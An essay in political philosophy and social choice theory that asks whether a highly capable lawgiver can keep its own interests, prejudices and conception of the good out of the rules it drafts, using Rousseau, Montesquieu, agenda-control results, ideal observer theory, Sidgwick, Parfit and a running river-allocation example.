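# Can a powerful designer's values be kept out of the rules it writes?

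## The problem of the impartial lawgiver

The problem of the impartial lawgiver, an old one in ethics and political philosophy, is whether a society can benefit from an able person's work on its laws without also living under that person's preferences. Ancient writers told of single founders, such as Lycurgus at Sparta, who gave whole peoples their institutions, and Hill (2015), in *Founding and Re-Founding*, traces how the figure returned in eighteenth-century French thought. Modern states mostly give the job to conventions, committees and expert drafters, but the difficulty is much the same. The designer, meaning the person, body or other agent that drafts a society's rules, usually knows more than others about what the rules will do, and has its own views about what they ought to do.

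Philosophers and constitution-makers have proposed different remedies. Some take away whatever the designer could gain. Others keep the designer ignorant of facts it might exploit, bind it to a procedure, make it take its values from the people governed, require their consent, or restrict it to rules that people with different values can accept. To judge any of these remedies, we need to know what it should keep out, but the classic statements of the problem conflate several things.

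### Rousseau's legislator

In *The Legislator*, a chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762), the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau concluded that "it would take gods to give men laws". Finding the rules best suited to a nation, he wrote, would take a superior intelligence that sees all the human passions and feels none of them. It would have to know our nature "through and through" without sharing it, and be willing to work for our happiness even though its own did not depend on us. It would also have to work in one century for a glory that comes in the next.

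These conditions are in tension. People mostly learn what a passion is by having it, and a being whose happiness doesn't depend on us has no obvious reason to help us. The only motive Rousseau gives is distant glory, which the designer would still gain for itself.

Rousseau had no such intelligence available, so he relied on limits to the lawgiver's office. He argued that no one should command both men and the laws, or else the laws become "the ministers of his passions". His legislator is neither a magistrate nor the sovereign, and the office is not part of the constitution it sets up. Rousseau pointed to Lycurgus, who resigned his throne before giving laws, and to cities that had foreigners write theirs. He also held that no draft had force until the people had voted on it. By his account, Rome came close to destruction because it put legislative authority and sovereign power in the same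 hands.

So the legislator has a task beyond human powers and no authority to carry it out. Worse, Rousseau noticed, people who have never lived under good laws lack the outlook that would let them recognise them. The legislator can neither order them to accept the draft nor argue them into it, so he has to work by "persuading without convincing", which Rousseau thought had in practice always meant crediting the gods with the legislator's own ideas. Dahlbeck and Lilja (2024), in *Rousseau's lawgiver as teacher of peoples*, read the figure as a fictional teacher who must make people want the laws they will then enact. On this reading, the people keep the right to legislate but the lawgiver reforms the desires that guide how they use it, so taking command away from the designer achieves much less than it first seemed to.

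The designer's freedom depends partly on the people being governed. Hill argues that Rousseau reserved this sort of founding for peoples whose institutions had not yet settled, and that he saw the Corsicans this way. Poland was an old state, so on Hill's reading Rousseau advised it to build on its existing constitution and customs.

Rousseau's chapter also contains an ideal of society, though he did not present this as a difficulty. In his view, legislation is most perfect when each citizen is nothing, and can do nothing, without the rest. Many people would reject that ideal even if they had nothing to lose by it. An intelligence could feel no passion and have no stake, as Rousseau asked, and still write that ideal into law.

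### Interest, prejudice and conception of the good

Montesquieu had made a blunter claim fourteen years earlier. In *Of Legislators*, the last chapter of Book XXIX of his *Spirit of the Laws* (1748), he says that laws always conform to the passions and prejudices of the legislator. Sometimes these only tinge the laws, and sometimes "they remain, and are incorporated with them". As evidence, he lists five writers. In his account, Aristotle gave way at times to his jealousy of Plato and at times to his passion for Alexander the Great. Plato was angry at the tyranny of the Athenian people. Machiavelli idolized Cesare Borgia, the Duke of Valentinois. Thomas More wanted to govern every state with the simplicity of a Greek city, and the political theorist James Harrington was preoccupied with a republic for England.

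The mathematician and philosopher Condorcet, in *Observations on the Twenty-Ninth Book of the Spirit of Laws*, replied that Montesquieu had confused legislators with people who write about legislation. He doubted that Aristotle was so set on contradicting Plato, and denied that Machiavelli had Borgia in mind when he wrote his discourses on Livy. The complaint is fair, because Montesquieu supports his "always" with a few anecdotes about writers and doesn't show any of them making a law.

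Yet Condorcet supplied better evidence for the claim than Montesquieu did. He remarked that in almost every country owners can decide who gets their goods after death, because property owners made the laws. Later, as an example of a law founded on the nature of things, he gave a tax proportional to the net product of land. This tax was a favorite doctrine of one school of French economists, and according to a footnote in the published edition, Condorcet still held that school's opinions when he wrote. Montesquieu had also claimed, in the preface to *The Spirit of Laws*, that he drew his principles from the nature of things and not from his prejudices. Although both men appealed to the nature of things, they disagreed about whether all states should have the same laws. Condorcet thought a good law was good for everyone, while Montesquieu considered the love of uniformity a weakness of small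 minds.

But the property owners are doing something different from the believer in a land tax, as an example shows. Suppose a designer has to divide a river's water among farmers, a town and wildlife. In an ordinary year the river carries 100 units.

One designer owns the oldest farm in the valley. It writes a rule that whoever drew water first has the first claim to it. If the designer had lived in the town, it would have written a different rule. This draft is shaped by the designer's interest, meaning what it stands to gain or lose under a rule.

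Another designer owns nothing there, but comes from a place where everyone calls water that reaches the sea wasted. It defines "use" as water taken out of the channel and shares all 100 units between the farms and the town. The fish get nothing, though the designer never decided that they should. This is unexamined prejudice, close to what Montesquieu meant by the word in his preface, which is whatever makes people ignorant of themselves. He had already portrayed it in his novel *Persian Letters* (1721). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Baron de Montesquieu, Charles-Louis de Secondat* describes its hero, Usbek, as reflecting on just laws and religious toleration like an enlightened man, while at home in Persia his eunuchs keep his wives prisoner.

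Another kind of designer has thought about rivers for years and concluded that a living river is worth having whether or not anyone profits from it, so it reserves 40 units for the wildlife. It gains nothing from the rule and has overlooked nothing in writing it. It has written into the rule its conception of the good, which is its view of what makes a life or a society go well. Montesquieu's best examples are designers of this type. In another passage of *The Spirit of the Laws*, he called William Penn, the Quaker founder of Pennsylvania, a true Lycurgus because both men set their people on a singular path, even though Penn's object was peace and Lycurgus's was war.

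A rough way to tell these designers apart is to point out to each what it has done. The farm owner already knew, and selling the farm would remove the motive. The designer that forgot the fish may be surprised and rewrite its definition. The one that reserved 40 units will give its reasons, perhaps good ones. This makes a conception of the good the hardest of these things to keep out of the rules, because a designer that holds one believes it is true and sees no reason to leave it out.

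In practice, self-interest and sincere belief can be hard to separate. Someone who owns a farm can come to believe sincerely that farming is the noblest life. A rule that gives the first user first claim might come from greed, habit or a considered view about rewarding pioneers, and readers often cannot tell which from the text alone.

### Impartiality and neutrality

A designer is impartial when it gives no one's interests, including its own, extra weight because of whose they are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Impartiality* (2002, revised September 2026) starts from a more formal analysis by the philosopher Bernard Gert. An agent is impartial in a certain respect, toward a certain group, if and only if its actions in that respect are not influenced at all by which members of the group benefit or suffer. Whoever applies this definition has to choose the respect and the group.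 A designer can be impartial between farmers and townspeople without including fish in the group, and Gert's definition doesn't settle whether fish belong there.

Impartiality also does not mean equal portions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin, distinguishes equal treatment from treatment as an equal. If the valley has forty farms and a town of twenty thousand, giving each claimant a third of the river treats the claimants equally, but it hardly treats the people as equals, because it ignores how many of them there are and what they need.

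For a lawgiver, impartiality matters in choosing the rules rather than in applying them. Hooker, in *When Is Impartiality Morally Appropriate?*, imagines a man called Stephan who promotes a code of rules because it will benefit his own group, then applies it to everybody without favour. Stephan is impartial in applying the rules but partial in choosing them. Similarly, a river warden who strictly enforces "first to draw, first served", even against friends, does not correct the partiality of the farm owner who drafted the rule.

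Neutrality is the separate demand that the law not favour one conception of the good over another. Arneson, in *Liberal neutrality on the good*, reports that its supporters see it as an extension of religious tolerance, with the state staying out of disputes about how to live just as it stays out of disputes about how to worship. Patten, in *Liberal Neutrality* (2012), distinguishes several things the demand could mean. A state breaches neutrality of aim when it adopts a policy to make some conception of the good more or less successful. It breaches neutrality of justification when its fundamental reason for the policy includes a judgement about the worth of a particular conception. It breaches neutrality of effects when the policy can be expected to help some conceptions more than others, measured from a suitable baseline. Patten adds neutrality of treatment, which requires the policy itself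 to extend equivalent help or hindrance to rival conceptions.

The designer that reserved 40 units for wildlife shows that a rule can be impartial without being neutral. Suppose the designer has no stake in the valley and no friends there, and divides the other 60 units strictly by need. No one's interests get extra weight because of who they are, so the rule is impartial. But the designer made the reservation because it judges a wild river to be better than larger harvests, so the rule is not neutral in its aim or its justification. A farmer who thinks rivers exist to be used must now live by someone else's ideal. The farm owner's rule has the opposite defect, since it is partial but requires only a wish for water, not an opinion about the good life.

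Suppose the designer reserves the same 40 units for a different reason, which is that a strong current dilutes the town's sewage. The rule's aim and justification are now neutral, but lovers of wild rivers still get what they wanted and the irrigators still go short. Patten uses a similar case to object to the tests of aim and justification. Legislators might establish a church purely because doing so will strengthen the state's authority, and most people would still call the result non-neutral. Testing effects is also a problem, since any division of a scarce river will suit some ways of living better than others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy*, defenders of neutrality generally mention the test of effects only to set it aside. Calling a water code neutral therefore tells us very little unless the designer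 specifies whether it means neutral in aim, justification or effects.

Perfectionists reject neutrality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Perfectionism in Moral and Political Philosophy* explains, they hold that a state may promote the good even where citizens disagree about it, partly because some valuable ways of life will not survive without political support. If they are right, the designer needs to keep only unsound conceptions of the good out of its draft. A designer that decides to be neutral still takes a position on what matters. Patten, for example, bases his defense of neutrality on the value of a fair opportunity for self-determination, which he does not claim is neutral, and he treats neutrality as a weighty reason that other reasons can sometimes defeat.

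### What greater capability changes

Designers of ordinary ability often fail to get their own purposes into law. In *Of the Manner of Composing Laws*, Montesquieu cites a French rule that gave a disputed church post to whichever claimant outlived the other. Its makers wanted to end quarrels, but by his account it set the clergy fighting to the death. Such incompetence gives the governed a little protection, because a clumsy designer also tends to fail at writing its preferences into the rules. Rousseau's superior intelligence would be much less clumsy, and the powers he gave it directly affect whether anyone could keep its values out.

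A powerful designer foresees effects that others miss. For example, one draft of the water rule gives the farms 50 units and the town 30, and leaves the river the rest. Another gives the farms 50% of the flow, the town 30% and the river 20%. In an ordinary year of 100 units, the two drafts give the same result. In a dry year of 80, the river gets nothing under the first draft and 16 units under the second. A designer that expects decades of drought can therefore decide whether the fish survive through a clause that everyone else takes for an accounting detail.

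An able designer can also infer what others have hidden from it. If the valley's council tried to keep the draft impartial by not telling the designer which farm belongs to the designer's own family, it might work out the answer from the soil types, planting dates and yields in the files it needs for the job. A fact hidden from one designer may be clear to a more able one, and Rousseau wanted a legislator who knows human nature completely.

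The designer can also influence the people who judge its work. It has to explain its draft to the town, and it chooses which dry year to use as an example. Given more time, it could have the schools teach children to love the river or the harvest, and a later vote would partly measure how well those lessons had worked. Rousseau answered the charge that a legislator might merely be a gifted fraud by arguing that only wisdom can bind a people together for long. But when laws shape the people who live under them, their long survival is weak evidence of wisdom. Rousseau himself quotes Montesquieu's remark that rulers first establish the institutions and "afterwards the institutions mould the rulers".

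## How a designer's values enter the rules

### From first draft to use

A designer can write a preference into the rules without stating it. Suppose the valley's council hires the designer that wants a living river and, knowing its views, forbids it to reserve any water for wildlife. The designer still has to write a complete water code, and most of the decisions involved look like clerical work.

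The designer's values first enter when it decides which options the council will see. It could prepare three schemes for sharing a river's water, each with a map and a budget, and let the council choose freely among them. If all three happen to leave at least 20 units of water in the channel, the council decides how to divide the rest between farms and town, but the designer has already decided that the fish survive. The designer can't prepare every scheme, so it has to leave most of them out, and a council will rarely ask about a scheme it has never seen.

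To compare the schemes, the designer needs a measure of benefit. Suppose 10 spare units of water would let the farms sell crops worth another $200,000, or would supply 4,000 townspeople who would pay $150,000 for it. The farms rank first if the designer measures money, but the town does if the measure is the number of people supplied. Fish that nobody buys get no weight unless the designer also counts native species. The choice of what to measure therefore largely decides which scheme looks best, even if every measurement is accurate.

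The code also needs a rule for farmers who do nothing. Suppose it divides 50 units equally among the valley's forty farms and requires each farm to claim its 1.25 units by the end of March. If ten farms miss the date, 12.5 units go unclaimed. The designer has to decide whether that water stays in the river or passes to the other thirty farms, and it can guess that some farmers will forget.

A rule's definitions can affect how much water people get as much as its numbers do. A drought clause might cut everyone's withdrawals when the flow falls more than 10% below normal. If "normal" means the average of the last fifty years, say 100 units, a flow of 80 triggers the cuts. If it means the average of the last ten years, which were drier and averaged 85, the same flow is only about 6% below normal and doesn't trigger them.

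Other terms stay vague whatever the designer does. If the code bans "unreasonable harm to the river", the meaning depends on who hears the disputes, and a panel of biologists will probably read the phrase differently from a warden elected by the farmers. A designer can accept wording that everyone likes and put its preference into the clause that sets who hears disputes. It also decides how hard the code will be to amend, and so how long its other choices will last.

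A council member who checks this code clause by clause will find a respectable reason for each choice, and the designer may even believe those reasons.

### The order of votes

If the council no longer lets the designer draft the rules, only run the meeting, the designer still has agenda control, which is power over which options go to a vote and in what order.

Three council members are considering drafts A, B and C. One ranks them A, B, C from best to worst, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. In direct votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This circular majority preference is called a voting cycle. No draft is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other in a direct vote.

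A designer that wants A puts B against C first. B wins, and A then beats B. The other orders give other results, though no member changes a vote:

| First vote | Second vote | Result |
|---|---|---|
| B beats C | A beats B | A |
| A beats B | C beats A | C |
| C beats A | B beats C | B |

Whichever draft enters last wins, and the minutes would show two fair majority votes in each case.

The members can defend themselves by looking ahead. When B faces C in the first round, the member who ranks the drafts B, C, A can see that B would go on to lose to A, the draft this member likes least. If this member votes for C instead, C wins the first round and then beats A, so the designer's plan fails. But if the designer expects the members to look ahead, it can put A against C first and save B for last. Everyone can see that A would beat B in the final vote and that B would beat C, so the first vote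 is a choice between ending with A and ending with B. Two of the three members prefer A, so in this case the designer can still control the result by changing the order.

Finding the right order is also fairly easy. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (2015) covers two common methods. Under the amendment procedure, the winner of each vote faces the next option, as in the table. Under the successive procedure, members consider options one at a time until a majority accepts one. If members vote sincerely and the designer knows their preferences, a computer can quickly find an order that makes a chosen option win, whenever such an order exists. Under the successive procedure, the order can affect the result even without a cycle, because a Condorcet winner is sure to win only if it comes in one of the last two places.

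### McKelvey's theorem

Rules usually settle several questions together, which strengthens the designer's position. *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (McKelvey, 1976) treats policies as points in a space with two or more dimensions. In the valley, one dimension could be the farms' share and the other the river's. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy lies closer to it, and the group decides by majority vote. *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games* (Feld, Grofman and Miller, 1989) reports McKelvey's theorem that, when every policy would lose to some other policy, a chain of majority votes leads from any policy in the space to any other, with each new policy beating the one before.

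The condition is easy to meet because an unbeaten policy requires an unlikely symmetry of opinion. With an odd number of voters, every median line must pass through that policy. A median line is one with no more than half of the voters' ideal points on either side. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey extended the result to a much wider range of preferences than those based on simple distance.

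The results can be strange, as an invented example shows. The farms and the river get shares of the 100 units, and the town gets the rest. The town's member would ideally give the farms 20 units and the river 10, the farmers' member would give them 50 and 10, and the river's member would give them 20 and 40. The last three columns of the table give each draft's distance from each member's ideal, so smaller numbers are better.

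| Draft | Farms | River | Town | Town's member | Farmers' member | River's member |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 30 | 20 | 50 | 14.1 | 22.4 | 22.4 |
| First change | 30 | 1 | 69 | 13.5 | 21.9 | 40.3 |
| Second change | 11 | 1 | 88 | 12.7 | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| Third change | 57 | 41 | 2 | 48.3 | 31.8 | 37.0 |

Every change passes by two votes to one. After three votes, the town has 2 units of water, and all three members are worse off than under the original draft.

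This proof shows what a designer could do under favourable conditions, and real assemblies seldom meet all of them. Feld and colleagues point out that the designer must know everyone's preferences. Members must also vote for improvements they can barely detect. In the example, the river's member has to support the second change because it reduces a distance from 40.3 to 40.0. Members must vote sincerely, either because they don't know what is coming or because they don't act on what they know. The original draft must enter the voting at the start, whereas Anglo-American parliamentary procedure normally brings the status quo in last. If the council followed that procedure, its members would unanimously restore the original draft. Finally, there must be no limit on the number of proposals or the distance between them, though a real council would probably object when the town's share fell from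 88 units to 2.

Feld and colleagues also worked out how far a designer can move the outcome. Their limit depends on the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line. Its centre marks the middle of opinion in the assembly, and its radius measures how far opinion is from the symmetry that would produce an unbeaten policy. Each vote can move the outcome farther from the centre by at most twice that radius. If the radius is 1, moving a policy from a distance of 10 to a distance of 30 takes at least ten votes, and the proposals have to swing back and forth across the space. They expect the yolk to be small, relative to the spread of opinion, in most assemblies with more than a few voters. The three-member council was easy to manipulate partly because it had so few members.

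Moving policy toward the centre is much easier, and the designer needs at most two votes to reach any policy more central than the status quo. The theorem therefore exaggerates the danger from a designer with extreme values and is less informative about one with moderate values. A moderate designer can pick its favourite among many central policies and still appear to be following the assembly.

Scholars also disagree about how often voting cycles occur in real politics. The political scientist William Riker thought they were common enough to undermine the idea of a popular will, but Gerry Mackie disputed his evidence. Ingham (2013) thinks Mackie greatly overstated his case and finds no solid evidence that deliberation prevents cycles. But he doesn't accept Riker's conclusions either. He thinks cycles are a bigger problem for theories that give ordinary citizens a small role than for Rousseau's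 kind of direct democracy.

### A flying club and some laboratory committees

The best-known attempt to steer a real group by shaping its agenda took place in a flying club that had to decide how many aircraft to keep and of what types. Two of its members, Levine and Plott, studied group choice for a living. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how preliminary meetings had cut hundreds of thousands of possible fleets to a few hundred. Members held strong and conflicting opinions about those, and the club was to meet once and decide by majority vote. Levine and Plott had their own preferences about the fleet, and they used their opportunity to shape the agenda to steer the club's choice.

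A club can't compare a few hundred possible aircraft fleets in pairs at a meeting. Levine and Plott (1977) observed in *Agenda Influence and its Implications* that groups facing many alternatives often narrow the range and then work through what remains in a predetermined order. This can mean a series of questions, each of which eliminates some options. The club might settle the number of aircraft before the types, or the types before the number. Someone who wants many cheap aircraft has different allies on each question, so the order affects which fleets are still available when the club reaches the last question.

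Laboratory experiments matter here because a single meeting cannot show what the same members would have chosen under another agenda. Plott and Levine concluded from their experiments that, within some range of circumstances, someone can control a group's decision by controlling only its agenda. They added that nobody yet knew the limits of that range or the exact principles behind the effect.

An obvious limit of this early work was that committee members could hardly talk to one another. Several theories and some related experiments suggested that an agenda would matter less once people could discuss their options. In *Communication and Agenda Influence*, Cohen, Levine and Plott (1978) created a setting that encouraged discussion and found that the agenda was still the main factor in the final choice.

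*Mechanism Design with Public Goods* (Plott and Merlob, 2017), a later study from the California Institute of Technology (Caltech), casts the manipulator as an administrator who cannot add or remove options, pay anyone or change what anyone wants. The administrator can only organise the work, by creating subcommittees, assigning people and options to them, appointing chairs and naming a default. In the experiment, groups of ten students chose among fifteen options and earned money according to the final choice. Each of two five-member subcommittees picked a winner from its own seven options, and the whole group then voted between the two winners. The fifteenth option was the default, which everyone liked least.

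The researchers made the test hard by including an option, A, that would have beaten every other in a direct vote of all ten people. In one arrangement, they sent A to a subcommittee whose five members preferred G. The other subcommittee chose B, the researchers' target, and B then beat G in the full vote. This happened in all six trials of that arrangement. Across 30 decisions with five different targets, the group chose the target 27 times and A once. Random choice would have picked the target about twice.

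This method requires knowing everyone's preferences. Plott and Merlob also tried one that needs much less information. Only the chair of a subcommittee could second a motion, and the researchers appointed a chair whose favourite option was the target. The group reached the target in 10 of 30 decisions. Their theory predicted 12, because a chair who can block proposals still needs a majority to pass anything, and several options could often have been the outcome.

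Their abstract reports that participants thought the mechanism was fair, but the questionnaire only partly supports this. For the first method, 80% of participants thought the results accurately reflected preferences and 55% called the procedure fair. For the second, the figures were 25% and 15%. Participants noticed a chair with special powers, which gave the researchers rather weak control, but mostly failed to notice how people and options were assigned to subcommittees, which gave the researchers nearly complete control. If this holds outside the laboratory, complaints from people subject to the rules are a poor guide to how much the designer influenced the result.

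The participants were inexperienced, could not talk to each other and did not know that anyone was trying to steer them. About 94% of their votes were sincere. If an assembly suspected the administrator, its members could coordinate across subcommittees, and Plott and Merlob accept that this would weaken the administrator's control.

### Agendas that resist manipulation

The simplest protection is a question with only one dimension. Suppose five council members are deciding only how much water to leave in the river, and their ideal amounts are 0, 10, 20, 40 and 60 units. If each member likes an amount less the further it is from their ideal in either direction, their preferences are single-peaked. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains why cycles cannot then arise. With an odd number of voters, the median ideal beats every alternative, so 20 units will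 win any sequence of pairwise votes that includes it. The designer can still leave 20 off the list, or tie the question to a second one, such as who pays for the dams, which makes cycles possible again.

A procedure can also limit the designer's opportunities. *Propose or Vote* (2025) describes one that selects the Condorcet winner in a single round of voting, so the designer has no sequence of votes to arrange. The proof covers a simple setting where everyone knows how the members' favourite options are distributed, so it does not yet show that the procedure would work in a council whose members hide what they want.

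Anesi and Yu (2025), in *No Way Out*, argue that protecting a committee's decisions from the influence of the agenda has a drawback. They study a committee that repeatedly chooses a policy and learns about each policy by trying it. The outcome is independent of the agenda only if a Condorcet winner exists whatever the members have learned so far. They prove that under exactly this condition, an interest group never loses by forcing its favourite policy on the committee for a while.

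Suppose a committee would try policy Y this year and then policy X for the next two years, but a group that favours X imposes it a year early. In general this can backfire, because the members now learn about X before Y, and after a bad year with X they may turn to a third policy and never return to X. But if Y was a Condorcet winner at the start, it still beats every other untried policy after the year with X, so the committee must choose X or Y next. If it chooses X, the policy gets its two years immediately. If it chooses Y, it will have tried both policies once, just as it would have without interference, and it then chooses X in the third year. Either way, X gets at least the two years it would have had anyway.

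From this Anesi and Yu conclude that every such institution is open to manipulation by whoever sets the agenda or by special interests. In their model, though, "prone to capture" means only that a special interest would gain from capture, and they do not claim that any group is able to achieve it. A council could have an agenda-proof procedure and still be hard to bribe or pressure. The result does suggest that a designer that has lost control of the agenda could instead ask for a one-year trial of its favourite rule.

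### Defaults that nobody can avoid

Better procedure can reduce the designer's discretion over votes, but it can't remove all the other choices in a code. The code must still assign the unclaimed 12.5 units, for example. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler made the general point in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not an Oxymoron* (2003). They imagine the director of a cafeteria who finds that customers' choices depend on the order in which the food is set out. She could arrange it to make the customers better off, arrange it at random, or try to give them what they would choose on their own. Because what they choose depends on the arrangement, the last option may have no definite meaning, even though it sounds the most respectful. Sunstein and Thaler conclude that when some arrangement is inevitable, it makes little sense to object to influence as such, and that the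 director may as well help people while leaving them free to choose otherwise.

The argument implies that no code can leave people's behaviour untouched, but a designer who wants to be impartial need not choose a default in order to produce a particular effect. One clerk might leave unclaimed water in the river because that saves paperwork, and another because she wants more fish. Either default moves 12.5 units, but only the second clerk has put her conception of the good into the code.

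This difference affects how much water moves, as well as how much blame the clerk deserves. If farmers begin filing their claims on time, the first clerk does nothing, while the second has a reason to bring the deadline forward or lengthen the form. Intended effects also add up. Ten defaults might each shift 2 units either toward the river or away from it. If coin tosses set all ten, the shifts mostly cancel, and the total is on average about 5 units from zero. A designer that sets all ten to favour the river moves 20 units, even though each default looks harmless by itself.

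The reply is weaker when the designer can predict how every available default will affect every farm. A clerk who doesn't know what a default will do can honestly say that she didn't choose its effects. A designer with that foresight knows what it is choosing even when its stated reason is paperwork, and nobody else can easily check whether that was the real reason. It could flip a coin or ask the council to pick, but it would still choose which defaults go on the list, knowing what each one does.

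## Whether greater capability brings impartiality

A designer that foresees the effect of every clause has more ways to favour its own values than an ordinary designer. Some philosophers have hoped that it would also be less inclined to do so, because anyone who understood every person's situation well enough would come to judge impartially. If they are right, the best protection against a powerful designer's preferences is a wiser designer, and other safeguards matter only when nobody wise enough is available.

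### Smith's spectator and Firth's observer

The Scottish philosopher Adam Smith described an impartial judge of this kind in *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought we judge other people's conduct by imagining ourselves in their place and asking whether we would share the feelings they act on. To judge our own conduct, we have to imagine how it looks to an impartial spectator who understands our circumstances but has no part in them. He compared this to judging size. From his desk, distant mountains seemed no bigger than the window he saw them through, and he had to correct for the distance. The farm owner who wrote the valley's "first to draw, first served" rule likewise feels one failed crop at home more than a whole town's thirst, and taking the spectator's view would correct that bias.

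Unlike Rousseau's superior intelligence, Smith's spectator has ordinary human feelings. Smith did not expect clever lawmakers to consult it. In a passage he added to the 1790 edition, he warned about the "man of system", who so admires his own ideal plan of government that he moves people like pieces on a chessboard. Such a man may want nothing for himself, so Smith was warning more about lawmakers' conceptions of the good than about their self-interest.

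The American philosopher Roderick Firth used the spectator to define "right" in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952). To call an act right, on his analysis, is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, which we can think of as approval. Firth did not claim that such an observer exists. He gave it six properties, which the table applies to a designer writing the valley's water code.

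| Property | What it means | In the valley |
|---|---|---|
| Omniscient | Knows every fact except ethical ones | Knows which farms will fail in a drought |
| Omnipercipient | Can imagine all those facts vividly and at once | Pictures the dry riverbed as clearly as the lost harvest |
| Disinterested | Has no interest in any particular person or thing as such | Does not favour its own farm |
| Dispassionate | Has no emotion toward any particular person or thing as such | Bears no grudge against the town |
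| Consistent | Reacts in the same way whenever it considers the same act | Does not change its verdict with its mood |
| Otherwise normal | Resembles an ordinary human being in all other respects | Can still pity the hungry or love a river |

Firth left ethical facts out of the ideal observer's knowledge to avoid a circular definition. If the observer had to know what is right, we would need to know what is right before we could say who counts as an ideal observer.

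His definition of disinterest is narrower than it sounds. An interest disqualifies the observer only if it is particular, meaning that it depends on something we cannot describe without a proper name or a word like "I" or "here". The farm owner, who wants water for "my farm", fails this test. The designer that reserved 40 units for wildlife can still pass it, provided it wants every river to run free and has no special attachment to this one. Firth's conditions therefore remove the designer's interest and much of its prejudice, but they don't obviously remove its conception of the good.

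### Whether two ideal observers must agree

Richard Brandt, another American philosopher, raised this problem in *The Definition of an "Ideal Observer" Theory in Ethics* (1955). Two observers could have all of Firth's properties and still react differently to the same act, because people's reactions also depend on their upbringing, and none of those properties removes its influence.

Brandt had some evidence from his fieldwork among the Hopi of Arizona. In *Ethical Theory* (1959), he reported that Hopi children caught birds, tied them to strings and played with them so roughly that the birds seldom lived long. Hopi adults did not seem to think this wrong. Brandt looked for a factual belief that would explain their view, such as a belief that birds feel no pain, but found none. He concluded that the Hopi and their white neighbours probably differed in basic attitude, and that more facts would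 not remove the difference.

Such a difference is serious because Firth's definition refers to "any" ideal observer, so all of them must approve of something for it to be right, and all must disapprove for it to be wrong. If one approves of leaving 40 units in the river and another disapproves, the reservation is neither right nor wrong by this definition, and a designer that consulted the theory would get no answer.

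A defender can reply that Brandt's informants were not ideal observers. Perhaps none of them had imagined the bird's pain vividly enough, and they would have stopped the game if they had. Nobody can confirm or rule this out, because nobody has met an omnipercipient person, so the reply leaves agreement possible but gives little reason to expect it. The "otherwise normal" condition doesn't help much either, because a defender would have to say which society sets the norm before calling an observer who ignores the bird abnormal.

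Thomas Carson, in *The Status of Morality* (1984), accepted that ideal observers could disagree and developed a relativist version of the theory. His version may work as an account of morality, but it doesn't help the valley much. If the correct judgement can depend on whose reactions we idealise, a designer can idealise its own and sincerely arrive at a better informed version of what it already wanted.

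Others give the observer more properties. Campbell (2018) defines moral value by the response of a spectator who is properly informed, rational and benevolent, and traces the idea to Smith and his teacher Francis Hutcheson. Benevolence would rule out an observer who understands suffering perfectly and doesn't mind it. But two benevolent observers might still weigh the fish differently against the town, and each property we add to make them agree makes the verdict depend more on what we chose to add. In practice, a designer can only guess what an ideal observer would think, and it has to guess without the observer's advantages.

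### Sidgwick and Parfit on agreement

A stronger argument for convergence is that reason can discover what is worth wanting. In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), the English philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that one individual's good matters no more than another's from the point of view of the universe, and that a rational being should aim at good in general, not merely at some part of it. Together these principles require the farm owner to care as much about a stranger's good as about its own. Sidgwick thought that anyone who considered them carefully would see that they were true, much as one sees that an axiom is true.

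Even so, he didn't think reason could force everyone to be impartial. An egoist who claims that his happiness is good from the universe's point of view has to admit that other people's happiness is good too. But Sidgwick conceded that this argument did not work against an egoist who pursues his own happiness without making that claim. He ended the book without a way to settle conflicts between self-interest and duty by reason alone. He also believed that pleasure was the only ultimate good, so a lawgiver who followed him would be impartial but not neutral, since it would count the fish only if they could feel.

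Williams (2009), in *The point of view of the universe*, objected that Sidgwick's standpoint separates the theory that justifies conduct from the dispositions that make people who they are. This leads to an esoteric morality, in which those who understand the theory may have reason to keep it from everyone else. Sidgwick accepted something like this, allowing that it could be right to do in secret what it would be wrong to recommend openly. A perfectly impartial designer might therefore conceal the real basis of its laws, as Rousseau's legislator did by crediting his to the gods. From outside, it would look the same as a designer with something to hide.

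The British philosopher Derek Parfit defended a more careful claim in *On What Matters* (2011). He thought that people would have similar beliefs about what matters if they all knew the relevant facts, used the same concepts, reflected carefully on the arguments and were free from distorting influences. In his view, people often disagree because these conditions aren't met. The main difficulty is deciding what counts as a distorting influence. A lifetime of farming might distort someone's view of rivers or teach them something a visitor doesn't know. If we count an influence as distorting because it leads to disagreement, Parfit's claim becomes true by definition.

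Parfit's claim depends on two premises: that there are truths about what matters, or at least answers better supported than their rivals, and that careful thought tends to find them. Both premises concern belief, but a council that wants to trust a wise designer must also assume that the designer will act on what it believes. Even if the convergence Parfit describes were complete, a designer might still write a code it knew to be unfair.

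Agreement among the wise would not make a code neutral either. Even if they all correctly concluded that a living river is worth more than a larger harvest, a code based on that conclusion would still favour one conception of the good.

### Why an able agent might want anything

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), the philosopher David Hume argued that reason can tell us what is true and how to get what we want, but cannot supply our ends or move us without some desire. He held that desires are neither true nor false, so no discovery can refute them. In his example, reason does not forbid someone to prefer the destruction of the whole world to the scratching of a finger. On this view, a designer that learns more about the river will find better ways to get what it already wants, but will change its aims only if the new facts engage some other desire.

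Parfit's best-known reply is a case from his earlier book *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any pain that will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild pain on Wednesday, although he knows that Tuesday's agony will hurt just as much. A Humean has to call this preference very strange but not irrational, because the man has made no mistake of fact or logic. Most people find it irrational, and if they are right, desires can be open to rational criticism.

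Hume expected a good deal of moral agreement because he thought people share a capacity for sympathy and can correct its bias towards those close to them by taking a more general point of view. This agreement depends on human nature as well as intelligence, so even a highly intelligent agent might not share it if it lacked human sympathies.

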